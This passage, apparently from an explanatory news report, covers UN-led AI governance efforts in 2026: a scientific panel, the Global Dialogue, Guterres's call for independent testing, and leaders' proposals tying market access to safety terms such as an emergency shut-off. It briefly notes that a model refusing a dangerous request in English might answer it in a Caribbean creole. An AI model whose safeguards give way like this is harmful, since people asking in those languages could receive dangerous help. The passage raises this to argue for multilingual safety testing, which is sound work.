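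The UN already has two of the parts. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, gives all countries the same evidence. In July 2026 the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time that month, lets every country express its views. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

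Neither is a testing body, and Guterres's request for independent evaluation suggests that he did not think the existing arrangements were enough. In a brief published the day before the summit, the panel recommended that countries test AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a Caribbean creole. A few national institutes would struggle to do this testing alone.

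Governments have so far preferred voluntary promises. At the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the US and China, called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments to regulate it (The Daily Tribune, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). In September, leading executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

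Some leaders at Bridgetown wanted to use access to markets as leverage. President Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before selling in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a condition of sale that would let buyers shut off a model in an emergency. A small country could not easily impose such terms alone, but a large group of buyers might be able to.

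Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so governments can meet his deadline only if his successor takes up the proposal.
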